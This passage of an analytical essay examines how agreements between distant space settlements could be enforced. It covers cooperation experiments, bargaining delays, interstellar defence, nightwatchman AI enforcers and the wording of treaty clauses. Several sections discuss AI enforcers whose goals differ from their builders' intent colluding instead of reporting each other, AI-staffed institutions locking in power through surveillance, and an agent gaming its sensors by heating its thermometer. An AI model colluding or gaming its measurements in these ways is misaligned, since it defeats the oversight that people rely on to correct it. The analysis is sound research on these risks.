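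In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games that might end after any round with games of a fixed length. Subjects who met only once cooperated about 10% of the time. When each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, for an average of four rounds, experienced subjects cooperated in about 46% of first rounds. In games of exactly four rounds, their cooperation fell from about 35% in the first round to about 11% in the last. Backward induction is consistent with this drop but not with the initial cooperation.

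Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from more than a dozen experiments, with over 2,000 subjects and 150,000 choices. Subjects cooperated more often when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but this condition alone did not get most of them to cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was still a good choice for someone unsure whether their partner would cooperate.

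A 2011 experiment by the same two economists shows that people may not cooperate even when cooperation can be an equilibrium. In it, 266 New York University students played many repeated games with changing partners. In each round, a player who cheated an honest partner earned 50 points and the partner earned 12. If both cheated, each earned 25. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version of the game. The chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4. With a reward of 32 for mutual cooperation, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 0.72. Cooperation stayed low even at 3/4, just above that threshold. With a reward of 48, the threshold is only 0.08, and most subjects learned to cooperate when the chance was 3/4.

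Dal Bó and Fréchette used a stricter test to explain this. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always cheat. Grim trigger is the better choice if the continuation chance is at least 1 − (c − p)/(d − s), where s is the payoff to a cooperator whose partner cheats. At a reward of 32, this threshold is 0.82, so the game with a 3/4 chance fails the test. For Earl and Andy's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/3, compared with 1/2 under the ordinary test. If one response lag counts as one round, their highest tolerable r falls from 1.4 to about 0.8 in ten million a year.

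These experiments are weak evidence about parties in different galaxies. The subjects were mostly students playing for small sums, and they learned the result of each round within moments. They also played dozens of games, so they could learn from a bad start with one partner before meeting the next, while settlements that choose a policy for the next five million years get no such practice. An AI that can prove things about its own future conduct might also cooperate where students don't. Doubt about a partner can prevent cooperation that would benefit both sides, and this finding is the most likely to carry over because it follows from the payoffs as well as from the students' behavior.

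### How patience hardens the bargaining

The folk theorem does not determine which of many possible agreements the parties will choose. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that this choice gets harder as the shadow of the future gets longer. A party that cares more about later years loses more from a breach, which helps enforcement. But it also gains more from favourable terms, because it will live under them for longer, so it has more reason to hold out during bargaining.

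Fearon modelled the bargaining as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. Suppose there are only two possible deals. One gives Earl 2.5 a year and Andy 1.5, and the other gives them the reverse. Until they agree, each gets 1 a year. A party that holds out for another year loses the 0.5 it would have gained by giving in, but has a chance q of getting an extra 1 a year forever, which is worth 1/r today at a discount rate of r. Holding out and giving in are equally good when q = r/2. If each side gives in at that yearly rate, the combined rate is r, so the average wait for a deal is 1/r years.

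At the highest value of r at which each pair's trade could survive, the average deadlock lasts 29 years for neighbours 10 light-years apart and about seven million years for Earl and Andy. More generally, parties patient enough to sustain this trade across a lag of L years can expect a deadlock of at least 1.4L years. In this simple version, the parties lose half the gains from agreement to the wait however patient they are, so extra patience lengthens the delay without increasing the share they lose.

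The parties could avoid much of this by flipping a coin between the two deals, or by finding a third that gives each of them 2. They also have more reason to hurry while everyone is still in the Solar System, because a long deadlock gives some other group time to launch first. But Fearon's argument counts against relying on patience to replace an enforcer, because parties patient enough to keep an agreement across intergalactic distances also lose the least by holding out for better terms.

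### Whether anyone else would punish a cheat

So far the only punishment has been the injured party's refusal to cooperate. Other settlements could add to it, but each would prefer to leave that burden to another.

In theory, the parties can solve this by punishing anyone who fails to punish. Suppose Andy cheats Earl, and a third galaxy has promised to blockade Andy. If the third galaxy does nothing, a fourth can stop trading with it. Each galaxy must then act on reports of how others responded to earlier reports, and each link in the chain adds a delay of up to millions of years. The galaxies must also agree on who was at fault. If some alarms are false, a single one could lead galaxies to punish several innocent parties.

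A threat to stop trading is more credible than a threat of war, because a galaxy that has learned of Andy's cheating has its own reason not to trust him. But the news spreads slowly. Suppose Andy's partners are spread evenly through a sphere with a radius of 50 million light-years. News that leaves Andromeda at the speed of light reaches only a thousandth of them in five million years and an eighth in 25 million. The average partner is 37.5 million light-years away, so its response reaches Andy 75 million years after the news leaves. If Earl discovers the breach and announces it, the news starts spreading 2.5 million years later.

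Reputation is a better safeguard for new deals than for old ones. Nothing Andy sends can travel faster than light, so if his breach is visible from far away, the evidence reaches a prospective partner no later than any offer he makes afterwards. But if he has only replaced copies of Earl with hedonium, nobody outside Andromeda can see the difference, so they won't learn of the breach unless somebody inside transmits the news.

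### Whether interstellar defence beats attack

If a party could easily conquer another that cheated, it could threaten it with much more than the loss of trade. But 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, argues that in a war between two mature civilisations, each occupying a galaxy, the defender would have a large advantage. Its analysis assumes known physics and considers three kinds of weapon.

Lasers powered by many stars could deliver about 10^35 watts to one target. The energy that holds the Earth together is 10^32 joules, according to the video, so this would be enough to break the planet apart in about a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could therefore hit a planet or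 a star, whose future position is predictable, but not a habitat that changes course at random.

Fast projectiles can correct their aim on the way, but one travelling from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light arrives more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. Defenders who see it coming only have to nudge it off course, which takes much less energy than launching it did. An invasion fleet must also slow down. If it brakes with rockets, it points its exhaust at the defenders, making surprise harder, and then faces an enemy with all its industry at hand.

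Defenders have this advantage only if they have already scattered their people and machines among moving habitats and are watching the space around their galaxy. A civilisation concentrated on planets, as humanity is now, would be easy to destroy. The advantage should also be smaller between neighbouring stars, where attackers can aim a beam using information that is only years old. Forethought points out that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until new weapons overcame them, though it thinks the end of technological progress could make such an advantage permanent.

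Attackers have some advantages too. An attacker can concentrate on a target it chooses, while a defender has to protect everything it values. A party that wants only to destroy a rival does not care whether conquest would gain more resources than it uses. A party with a thousand galaxies could also overwhelm a rival with one, even if each unit of defence stopped ten units of attack. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, assumes that no defence works every time and argues that this favours restraint, because even a much weaker victim can deter an attacker if some retaliation might always get through.

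Fear could still lead to war without any prospect of gain. According to the "dark forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, a civilisation that finds another should strike immediately, before the other can. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of this decision and found that ten assume a known set of players. In Dam's model, no civilisation can be sure it has found everyone nearby, and unseen witnesses may attack or help the one deciding whether to strike.

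Dam's main example is a civilisation that has found a neighbour certain to attack it. Time runs in steps, each as long as a nearby civilisation needs to respond. If no third party acts, the civilisation can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of the next three steps if it strikes, and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else it believes, only if it puts the probability that some unseen party will act at 0.445 or less. This threshold falls to 0.398 over six further steps after the first, and to 0.039 over two hundred. The threshold is higher if all unseen parties are assumed to be farther away, reaching 0.768 over six steps if no response can arrive before the fifth.

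These thresholds allow for the least favourable beliefs, such as near-certainty that a stranger will help those who hold back and attack those who strike. Someone with more ordinary beliefs may still have a clear best choice at much higher probabilities. Dam does not recommend a course of action, and the result weakens simple arguments for peaceful cooperation as much as arguments for striking first. The result matters less for parties who leave the Solar System together and know each other, but they too could fail to detect a breakaway settlement or another civilisation.

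Strong defence makes some promises in a value-sharing agreement easier to keep and others harder. A promise not to invade an occupied galaxy needs little enforcement if an invader would lose more than it could gain. But the same defences protect a cheat from every punishment except the loss of trade. If others could reduce Andy's payoff from 1 to −10, the fraction in the response-lag condition would fall from 1/2 to 1/13, and the highest tolerable rL would rise from 0.69 to 2.6. If nobody can reach him, Andy can break a promise to run copies of Earl and lose only what he gained from the trade. To prevent this, an enforcer would have to be in place inside his territory before he built his defences.

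## Choosing who or what enforces the agreement

Four designs could put enforcement inside a settlement from the start. One institution could dominate everyone before departure and keep ruling wherever it spreads. A nightwatchman, an AI that enforces only a short list of rules, could travel on every probe. Several enforcers, perhaps one built by each party, could share a settlement and check each other. Or, instead of using a separate enforcer, the parties could build successors who want what the parties agreed to. Nobody has built any of these, so the comparison rests on argument and some mathematics.

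| Design | What it needs | What it can enforce | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant institution | Overwhelming power before departure, and AI staff that stay loyal | Any clause | A fault or takeover at the top affects everyone |
| Nightwatchman on every probe | Superior power in each settlement | A short universal code, and contracts that people choose to submit | A probe escapes without one, or every copy has the same fault |
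| Several enforcers | A lasting balance of power and a way to settle disputes | Clauses that they interpret alike | They deadlock or collude, or one outgrows the rest |
| Successors with a merged goal | A goal all parties accept, held by everyone with power | Whatever the goal covers | The successors' goals drift, or one party's share shrinks |

### One dominant institution

In Forethought's lock-in paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution staffed by AI could stay in power for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume that the institution starts with military and economic dominance that nobody can contest, tries to keep it, and can produce any number of AI agents that share its goals and keep sharing them. The argument depends most on these loyal agents, which nobody yet knows how to build.

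Human rulers need cooperation that people can refuse to give. An institution whose own AI agents supplied its energy, goods and soldiers could survive a strike by everyone else. Its opponents could hurt it only by taking action, such as building a weapon, which loyal AIs could watch for. The paper estimates that in 2022 it cost roughly $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain has, or more. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, but the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade.

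Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution could manage with much less surveillance than that. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for regions it did not yet govern. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, if hearing them could change its agents' goals, though they think this unlikely. It would also need AI as capable as anyone else's, because a weaker system may not understand what a stronger one is planning.

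They make exceptions for alien civilisations, which could be stronger at first contact, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and physical events that affect the whole universe. According to the models they consider best, the first sighting of aliens is billions of years away. Cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised enough.

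The institution could not govern Andromeda by sending orders from the Solar System. The paper proposes that each expedition could carry the same stable values, so that every branch would stay true to the original without instructions. The institution would then consist of local copies, much like a network of nightwatchmen but with control over more of people's lives.

For parties with different values, the hard part would be founding the institution. Earl and Andy would have to give one body enough power to overpower them both, and each would fear that the other might capture it. If they succeeded, the institution could enforce even promises about what runs on private computers. An institution that nobody can overthrow could still let people change the system by voting, as the paper points out, but its founders would have to provide for that.

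### A nightwatchman on every probe

The political philosopher Robert Nozick used "nightwatchman state" for a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Its space governance supplement mentions in passing that every colonising probe might have to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman to stop the colony from seizing space that belonged to others. Forethought's essay of August 2026 develops this suggestion. It adds that the idea did not originate in the supplement, and that people at the Future of Humanity Institute had been thinking along these lines for some time.

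The plan begins with a ban on launching without a nightwatchman. Probes that are very slow or cannot copy themselves could be exempt, since they pose no threat. Forethought would delay all other launches until people had reflected on the rules, and preferably until technology was close to its limits and designers knew which dangers to guard against. Sending nightwatchmen after the probes would be reckless, because a settlement with a head start might outrun or overpower them. Like the earlier ban on launching before the terms are ready, this one needs its own enforcement in the Solar System.

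On arrival, the nightwatchman has to become and remain the strongest power in the settlement. It monitors industrial growth and any attempt to build another superintelligence. It allows another superintelligence to run only if that system shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.

The nightwatchman also lets a probe leave only if the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and the launch obeys the agreed rules against wasteful racing. The copy then enforces the same conditions in the next settlement, so the code spreads even to places nobody had planned to settle. But a single escaped probe could found a line of settlements without nightwatchmen, and those settlements could take empty systems assigned to others.

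Forethought thinks the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility to catch every launch. A one-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed carries about 5.5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to about 130 megatons of TNT. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 1.5 billionths of a second, so a settlement that used its star's whole output could easily hide the launch in its energy accounts. Nobody knows whether a probe that small could found a colony, but if it could, the nightwatchman would have to monitor small workshops too.

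Within the settlement, the nightwatchman enforces a narrow universal code, which requires people to respect property rights, not to endanger the universe and not to create suffering on an astronomical scale. It might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone. In other matters people govern themselves. The rules need not all be enforced equally strictly, because a few tax evaders do no lasting harm, whereas triggering vacuum decay even once would destroy everything.

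Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and all time, to be far below one. If 20 billion galaxies each had a hundred billion settled stars, with one nightwatchman per star, there would be 2 × 10^21 nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each could have at most one chance in 2 × 10^23 of ever failing. Nobody could establish that by trial and error, so confidence would have to come from proofs and layers of backup. Only dangers that can spread from one settlement to the rest require this much reliability; a failure to prevent torture in one place could be terrible without weakening protection anywhere else.

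The plan also lets people in different star systems ask the nightwatchmen to enforce private contracts. This would remove the main obstacle to trade between Earl and Andy. The nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect the machines Andy had promised to Earl and compel him to run the copies. If the nightwatchman took a year to catch Andy and respond, the earlier condition for cooperation would hold at discount rates up to 69% a year, compared with 0.000014% when Earl had to respond from Earth. The nightwatchman could also stop Andy from launching towards an empty galaxy he had promised to leave alone, which no amount of patience would prevent.

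Enforcing contracts requires more intrusive inspection than enforcing the rest of the code, since the nightwatchman has to know exactly what a computer is running. Andy would agree to this inspection when he signed, and it could be limited to the machines he had promised. The nightwatchman would also have to refuse to enforce contracts obtained by threats, or it would help extortionists collect. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a similar proposal for keeping the peace on Earth, includes a ban on extortion but leaves open where hard bargaining ends and extortion begins.

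Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable security and a precisely specified task, but accepts that perfect reliability isn't possible today. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Forethought's essay suggested experimenting inside the Solar System first. People would get ten times more resources at each step, and everyone could see what went wrong before the distances became large.

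### Enforcers that watch one another

Parties who cannot agree on one enforcer could each build their own. *A night-watchman ASI* describes an arrangement in which a Chinese system oversees the United States and its allies while an American system oversees the rest of the world. It also suggests dividing the work by function, so that one system decides what to do, another checks that the decision follows the rules, and a third carries it out.

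Under this arrangement, Earl's side and Andy's side would each send an enforcer to Andromeda, and each enforcer would have access to the other's records. Neither side would then have to trust a machine the other had built. But the two enforcers might interpret a clause differently. The essay gives the example of an American watchman that tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and a Chinese one that tries to stop the American one from intervening, but it offers no solution. Governments could step in on Earth, but two enforcers in Andromeda would need a tie-breaking rule from the start, such as a third enforcer with a casting vote or a default that applies until they agree.

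They would also have to stay about equally strong. If one enforcer's resources grew a millionth a year faster than the other's, it would be about 2.7 times as strong after a million years and 22,000 times after ten million. The agreement could fix the resources of each and have them correct any imbalance, but they would have to do this while the weaker one was still strong enough to insist on it.

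Enforcers could also collude. If two of them had goals their builders did not intend, each could gain more by making a private deal than by reporting the other. Building them separately makes this less likely only if it gives them different faults.

### Successors with a merged goal

Earl and Andy could avoid most of this policing by building a single successor that cares about both their aims. The simplest way to merge aims is to add them up. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much someone values it. If Earl's is U_E and Andy's is U_A, the successor maximises

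w_E U_E + w_A U_A,

where the weights w_E and w_A add up to 1.

Suppose each has 100 units of resources in his own galaxy. As before, Earl values a unit spent on copies of himself at 3 in Andromeda and 1 at home, and Andy values a unit of hedonium at 1 in either place. If each uses his own galaxy for his own purposes, each gets 100. Now suppose the successor gives Earl's values a weight of 1/4 and Andy's a weight of 3/4. In the Milky Way, a unit counts for 3/4 as hedonium and only 1/4 as copies of Earl, so the successor fills that galaxy with hedonium. In Andromeda, both uses count for 3/4, so the parties can tell the successor to divide the galaxy equally. Each then gets 150.

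These weights seem to favour Andy only because the two men's numbers are on different scales. If Earl divided all his numbers by three, equal weights would produce the same division. Equal weights therefore guarantee nothing until the parties agree on a common scale.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that when the parties share the same beliefs, any policy that leaves no way to help one party without hurting another maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two nations that build one powerful machine but disagree about how the world works, and showed that fixed weights are not enough in that case.

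*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

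A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. Once the robot has seen the cake, the colour doesn't affect what either person would gain from a slice, so it has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. With equal weights it always halves the cake, because two people gaining 20 each is a larger total than one person gaining 30 from the whole cake.

Critch's rule multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed. For Earl and Andy, the ratio of the weights becomes

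w_E × P_E(observations) : w_A × P_A(observations).

In the cake example, a red cake changes the ratio from 1:1 to 9:1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then counts for 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 for halving it. The machine also uses each party's own beliefs about what will happen when it estimates how well an action will serve that party.

Under this rule, an equal split may not stay equal. Suppose Earl and Andy start with equal weights, and Earl is 90% confident that the density of dark energy is constant, while Andy is 10% confident. If it turns out to be constant, Earl's weight rises to 90%. A second bet at the same odds would raise his weight to almost 99% if he won, or make their weights equal again if Andy won.

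The effect on their resources depends on how much each values having more. If each party's utility is the logarithm of its resources, its share equals its weight, so a 50:50 division becomes 90:10 after one bet. If utility is proportional to resources and both want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, whoever has the larger weight gets them all.

A small but lasting difference in accuracy can have as large an effect. Suppose an event happens in 60% of centuries, and Earl always gives it a 60% chance while Andy gives it 50%. Earl's weight relative to Andy's rises by 20% in each century when the event happens and falls by 20% in each century when it doesn't. After 100 centuries with 60 such events, Earl has about 88% of the weight. After 500 centuries, he has more than 99.99%. If Andy learned from his mistakes, his predictions would become as accurate as Earl's and the shift would stop,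 but he would not regain the weight he had lost.

Both would agree to this at the start, since each expects the other to be wrong more often. But once Andy has lost, he would prefer the original split. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must still uphold their contract after events have resolved its implicit bets. A merged successor can uphold it if the successor holds all the power in a settlement. But if Andy's descendants live there with their own aims and weapons, the successor must also be strong enough to enforce the contract against them.

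The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. Real negotiators might misstate their beliefs to get better odds.

Parties who want equality to last can guarantee each party a minimum share, but they then expect to gain less. In the cake example, a guaranteed half lowers Alice's and Bob's expected gains by 7 each. The parties should also keep protections for others, such as a ban on torture, out of the weighted sum. Otherwise the ban would weaken whenever the party that cared most about it made a bad prediction about something unrelated.

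### One design or many

If all nightwatchmen are identical, one bug could disable them all. Forethought considers giving settlements nightwatchmen of different designs, but notes that more designs raise the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that leaves its settlements unguarded. The parties can use one design everywhere, or ten designs that each guard a tenth of the territory.

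| | One design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some territory is unguarded | 1% | 9.6% |
| Average share of territory unguarded | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of losing everything, if failures stay local | 1% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Chance of losing everything, if any failure destroys everyone | 1% | 9.6% |

The 9.6% is 1 − 0.99^10, the chance that at least one of ten designs has a flaw. If failures stay local, ten designs are safer because they nearly eliminate the risk of losing everything, while the average loss stays the same. If any unguarded region would destroy everyone, for example through vacuum decay, a single design is nearly ten times safer.

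Nobody knows which case applies. Binder's estimate, cited earlier, gives a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay on purpose. If so, ten designs carry a greater risk of total loss than one only if an unguarded tenth of the territory would have more than about a 40% chance of triggering decay, assuming physics allows it. Spreading the designs out never reduces the average amount of territory lost, so a party that cares only about that average would favour the single design even if the chance of an unguarded tenth triggering decay were small. The case for ten designs depends on caring especially about avoiding total loss.

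It may be better to put two different designs in every settlement and let either one stop a dangerous act. A settlement would then be unguarded only if both failed, and the chance of that is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. This is lower than the risk with a single design or with ten separate ones, whether or not failures spread.

The drawback is that a flaw in either design could now block something harmless, and there is about a 2% chance that at least one has a flaw. Requiring both enforcers to agree before acting would make them less likely to interfere wrongly but more likely to miss a real danger. The parties could choose the rule separately for each clause. They might let either enforcer halt a suspicious experiment or launch, since a delay usually does little harm, but require both to agree before seizing anyone's property.

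All these figures assume the two enforcers' flaws are independent, which is optimistic if the same engineers or AI systems design both. If a tenth of the flaws were common to both, the chance that both fail would rise from 0.01% to about 0.11%, which is still about a ninth of the chance that a single design fails.

### Power, surveillance and property

Any enforcer strong enough to stop a settlement from breaking the rules could also rule it. Splitting the power between several enforcers reduces this danger, as does limiting an enforcer to a narrow set of rules, provided that it keeps to them. A settlement without an enforcer may still get a tyrant, and if territory is easy to defend, nobody outside could remove him. But a fault in a design shared across settlements would be worse than a local tyrant, because it could subject all of them at once. The danger seems a decisive reason not to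 build such an enforcer now, and parties could overcome this objection later only if they had a reliable way to check how the enforcer was built.

Surveillance raises a similar problem. Forethought says no present government should have this power, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It hopes that an AI inspector could search for specific violations and reveal nothing else. For example, the inspector of Andy's computers might report only whether he was running the promised copies of Earl. This would protect his privacy from other people but not from the inspector. Forethought accepts that some people would value the future less under any such system, and suggests the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once regions have lost contact.

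Some critics doubt that present property claims would survive superintelligence. A claim to a galaxy is an entry in a human record and has no force unless somebody powerful backs it, which an AI with its own aims would have little reason to do. An enforcer would supply that backing only if people first built one that honoured the claims. Present property law could carry over into the age of superintelligence if AI systems keep following instructions written by existing companies and governments. Otherwise, the parties will have no enforcer to choose.

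Even if the claims survived, they might not deserve protection. *A night-watchman ASI* imagines that in 1700 England had signed a treaty giving Canada to the other major powers in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Hardly anyone would feel bound by it today, because the signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. The essay therefore proposes that the watchman block premature claims to space.

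*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* adds that people might sell their shares of space too early and too cheaply. In Russia's voucher privatisation after the Soviet collapse, citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them for little, and within a decade control had passed to a few owners. The essay proposes banning the sale of shares of space. According to the essay, the AI 2040 supplement instead considers a waiting period before sale and a gradual release of resources, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. A nightwatchman could enforce either scheme, since it can protect resources whether or not anyone owns them yet.

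## Writing terms that survive changes in concepts

Any enforcer can apply a clause only if its words still have a clear meaning. In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed a treaty dividing a world that neither had mapped, and within thirty years they were disputing its meaning. The dispute arose partly from poor measurement and partly from concepts that no longer fitted the world.

### A line that nobody could measure

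Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and fifteen months later Spanish and Portuguese envoys signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The document collection *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* includes an English translation. The envoys agreed on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Portugal got the lands to the east and Spain those to the west, and each had to surrender anything its ships found on the other's side.

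Columbus was at sea again when the envoys negotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, so they allowed for discoveries they had not yet heard about. Anything Spanish ships had found by 20 June 1494 would go to Portugal if it lay within 250 leagues of the Cape Verde islands, and to Spain if it lay in the remaining 120 leagues before the line. Ships carrying equal numbers of experts from each side were supposed to survey the line within ten months, but in 1495 the Spanish monarchs agreed to a postponement. According to Ingenieros Navales' *El Tratado de Tordesillas* (2022), the expedition never took place.

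The treaty did not specify how long a league was or which of the Cape Verde islands to measure from, and navigators had no accurate way to find longitude at sea. Columbus's son Hernando Colón, who advised Spain, collected estimates of the Earth's circumference that ranged from 5,100 to 12,500 leagues. Along the equator, 370 leagues would be 26 degrees of longitude on the smallest estimate and 11 on the largest.

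The treaty did not address the far side of the globe, which became a problem when Magellan's expedition reached the Moluccas, the Spice Islands, by sailing west. An introductory note from the Habele Institute describes the Portuguese court as oblivious to what it might lose in Asia if the line were extended around the world. Many people assumed that the line did continue and divided the world into equal halves. Colón replied that the treaty contained no such rule, and he claimed Persia, Arabia and India for Spain as well.

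The two sides also disagreed about what it meant to have "found" land. Portugal said its ships had found the Moluccas first. Spain answered that finding land required taking possession of it. Spain also argued that even if Portugal was right, the case was "omitted and unprovided for by the treaty", so ordinary law applied, which gave new land to its first occupier.

In 1524 Spain and Portugal each sent nine judges to meet near Badajoz, on their border. The judges argued for weeks about where to start measuring. Spain wanted to start from the westernmost Cape Verde island, and Portugal from one about four degrees farther east. Their globes differed by far more, with the Moluccas 137 degrees east of the island of La Sal on Portugal's and 183 degrees east on Spain's. The true figure is about 150, so each side erred in its own favour.

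If the line did continue around the globe, Portugal owned everything up to 180 degrees east of it. The Moluccas lay about 160 degrees east of the line by Portugal's figures, 210 by Spain's and 174 in reality. Starting from a different island would have changed these numbers by about four degrees, too little to change who owned the Moluccas under any of the three figures. The judges voted in national blocs and adjourned.

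The two kings ended the dispute in 1529 with the Treaty of Zaragoza. Princeton University Library notes that Charles of Spain needed money for his European wars. He sold his claim to the Moluccas for 350,000 ducats, with the right to buy it back at the same price. The treaty dealt with measurement by relying on an agreed chart, and each king was to keep a signed and sealed copy. The position of the Moluccas on the chart would count even if the real islands lay somewhere else. The treaty also drew a new line on the far side of the world, 297½ leagues east of the Moluccas, so nobody had to decide whether the old treaty had halved the world or who had "found" the islands.

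Other clauses of the Treaty of Zaragoza would suit parties separated by long delays. Spanish crews already in the region faced penalties only after news of the treaty reached them. Spices of uncertain origin went into a joint deposit until ships from both sides could establish where they came from. But Ingenieros Navales reports that nobody ever respected the limits, and Spain later colonised the Philippines, which lie on Portugal's side of the 1529 line.

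Parties dividing galaxies could sign a catalogue that names an owner for every known galaxy and stays binding even if later measurements place a galaxy on the other side of a boundary. This would settle in advance how to handle measurement errors, but it would not settle who owns something outside the catalogue that a later discovery makes valuable.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

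An ontological change, a change in the basic concepts used to describe the world, can leave a goal or a clause without a clear meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of a machine that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to something its new model does not contain.

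De Blanc looks for a way to translate the machine's goal from one theory to another, rather than define it by the machine's sensor readings. The readings mean the same under any theory, but they are only a proxy for the state of the world, and the machine might manipulate them, for example by heating its thermometer.

The method applies to simple models with a finite number of states. The old model assigns a value U_old(j) to each state j. The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, the probability φ(j|s) that it corresponds to the old state j. The value of the new state is then

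U_new(s) = Σ φ(j|s) U_old(j), summed over all the old states j.

To choose φ, a computer also needs a second map, from old states to new ones. It translates a state of the new model into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, and translates the result back. If the maps are good, the result nearly matches the new model's direct prediction. The computer runs the same test in the other direction and checks that both models lead to the same sensor readings. It then adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

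De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map found in ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle position about evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four positions, the fourth of the five positions would now have a utility of 1 and the middle one about a half.

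De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, so two settlements that ran it separately might translate the same goal differently unless they had agreed on the procedure.

A deeper problem for a treaty is that the method uses only the structure of the models. Suppose two computers respond identically to everything, but one of them runs a mind that suffers. If the old model records no difference in how they behave, swapping them in the map leaves the score unchanged, so the method cannot determine which computer a ban on torture should cover. The method also needs a number for every state of the old model, which no treaty clause supplies.

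### Four ways to word a clause

Negotiators can word a clause in physical quantities, word it in moral terms, or state its purpose. They can also refer disputes to a stored judge, a mind preserved to apply the agreement. The right choice depends on the clause.

| Wording | "No torture" | "Half the resources" |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantities | Misses kinds of mind that nobody listed | Easy to check, but equal amounts may stop being equally useful |
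| Moral terms | Covers new kinds of mind, but the parties may disagree about which can suffer | Gives no common unit if the parties value different things |
| Stated purpose | Helps if the parties share the purpose | Helps little, because each party has its own |
| Stored judge | Can consider new kinds of mind, if it can understand them | Can adjust the shares, but moving resources may be impractical |

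A ban on torture written in physical terms might list patterns of activity in human nerve cells. It would miss a digital mind, which has no nerve cells, and it might forbid a surgeon from stimulating an anaesthetised patient's nerves. A ban on "suffering" would still apply if a better theory replaced neuroscience. But the parties might disagree about whether a mind can be a victim if someone later erases its distress and every memory of it. They may also fail to consider some victims at all. The treaties of Tordesillas and Zaragoza allotted inhabited islands without giving their inhabitants any say.

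Stating a ban's purpose helps extend it to cases nobody foresaw. If the text gives examples of torture and says the aim is to protect every being that can suffer, an interpreter can ask whether a new practice resembles the examples in ways relevant to that aim. This works less well for dividing resources, because Earl wants room for copies of himself and Andy wants hedonium, and each could cite his own purpose as a reason to take more. They might both want to keep either side from becoming strong enough to conquer the other, but that shared purpose would rule out only large imbalances.

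Physical wording seems better for resources, since both sides can count galaxies or estimate mass. Energy is a poor unit, because general relativity gives no agreed total for an expanding universe. Mass is also flawed, because its usefulness depends on technology. Suppose Earl's galaxies contain 100 units of ordinary matter and 400 of dark matter, while Andy's contain 100 and 600. The division is equal as long as only ordinary matter is useful. If someone finds a way to use dark matter, Earl has 500 usable units and Andy has 700.

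The phrase "half the resources" does not specify what happens next. Andy can argue that each side keeps the galaxies it received. Earl can argue that Andy owes him 100 units, which Andy might provide by running more copies of Earl in Andromeda. The parties should choose between these readings before they know who will gain from a discovery. If they want the allocation to be final, they can state that it stands whichever resources later turn out to be useful.

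They could also assign each galaxy by lot, which would make large imbalances unlikely even in resources they did not yet know about. If 20 billion galaxies each contained the same amount of some undiscovered resource, each party's share would typically fall within 0.0004 percentage points of half. Galaxies differ, so the real spread would be wider, but it would still be small unless a few galaxies held most of the resource. However, each party would have the other as a neighbour almost everywhere, and the lottery would not allocate anything found between galaxies.

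### Asking a stored judge

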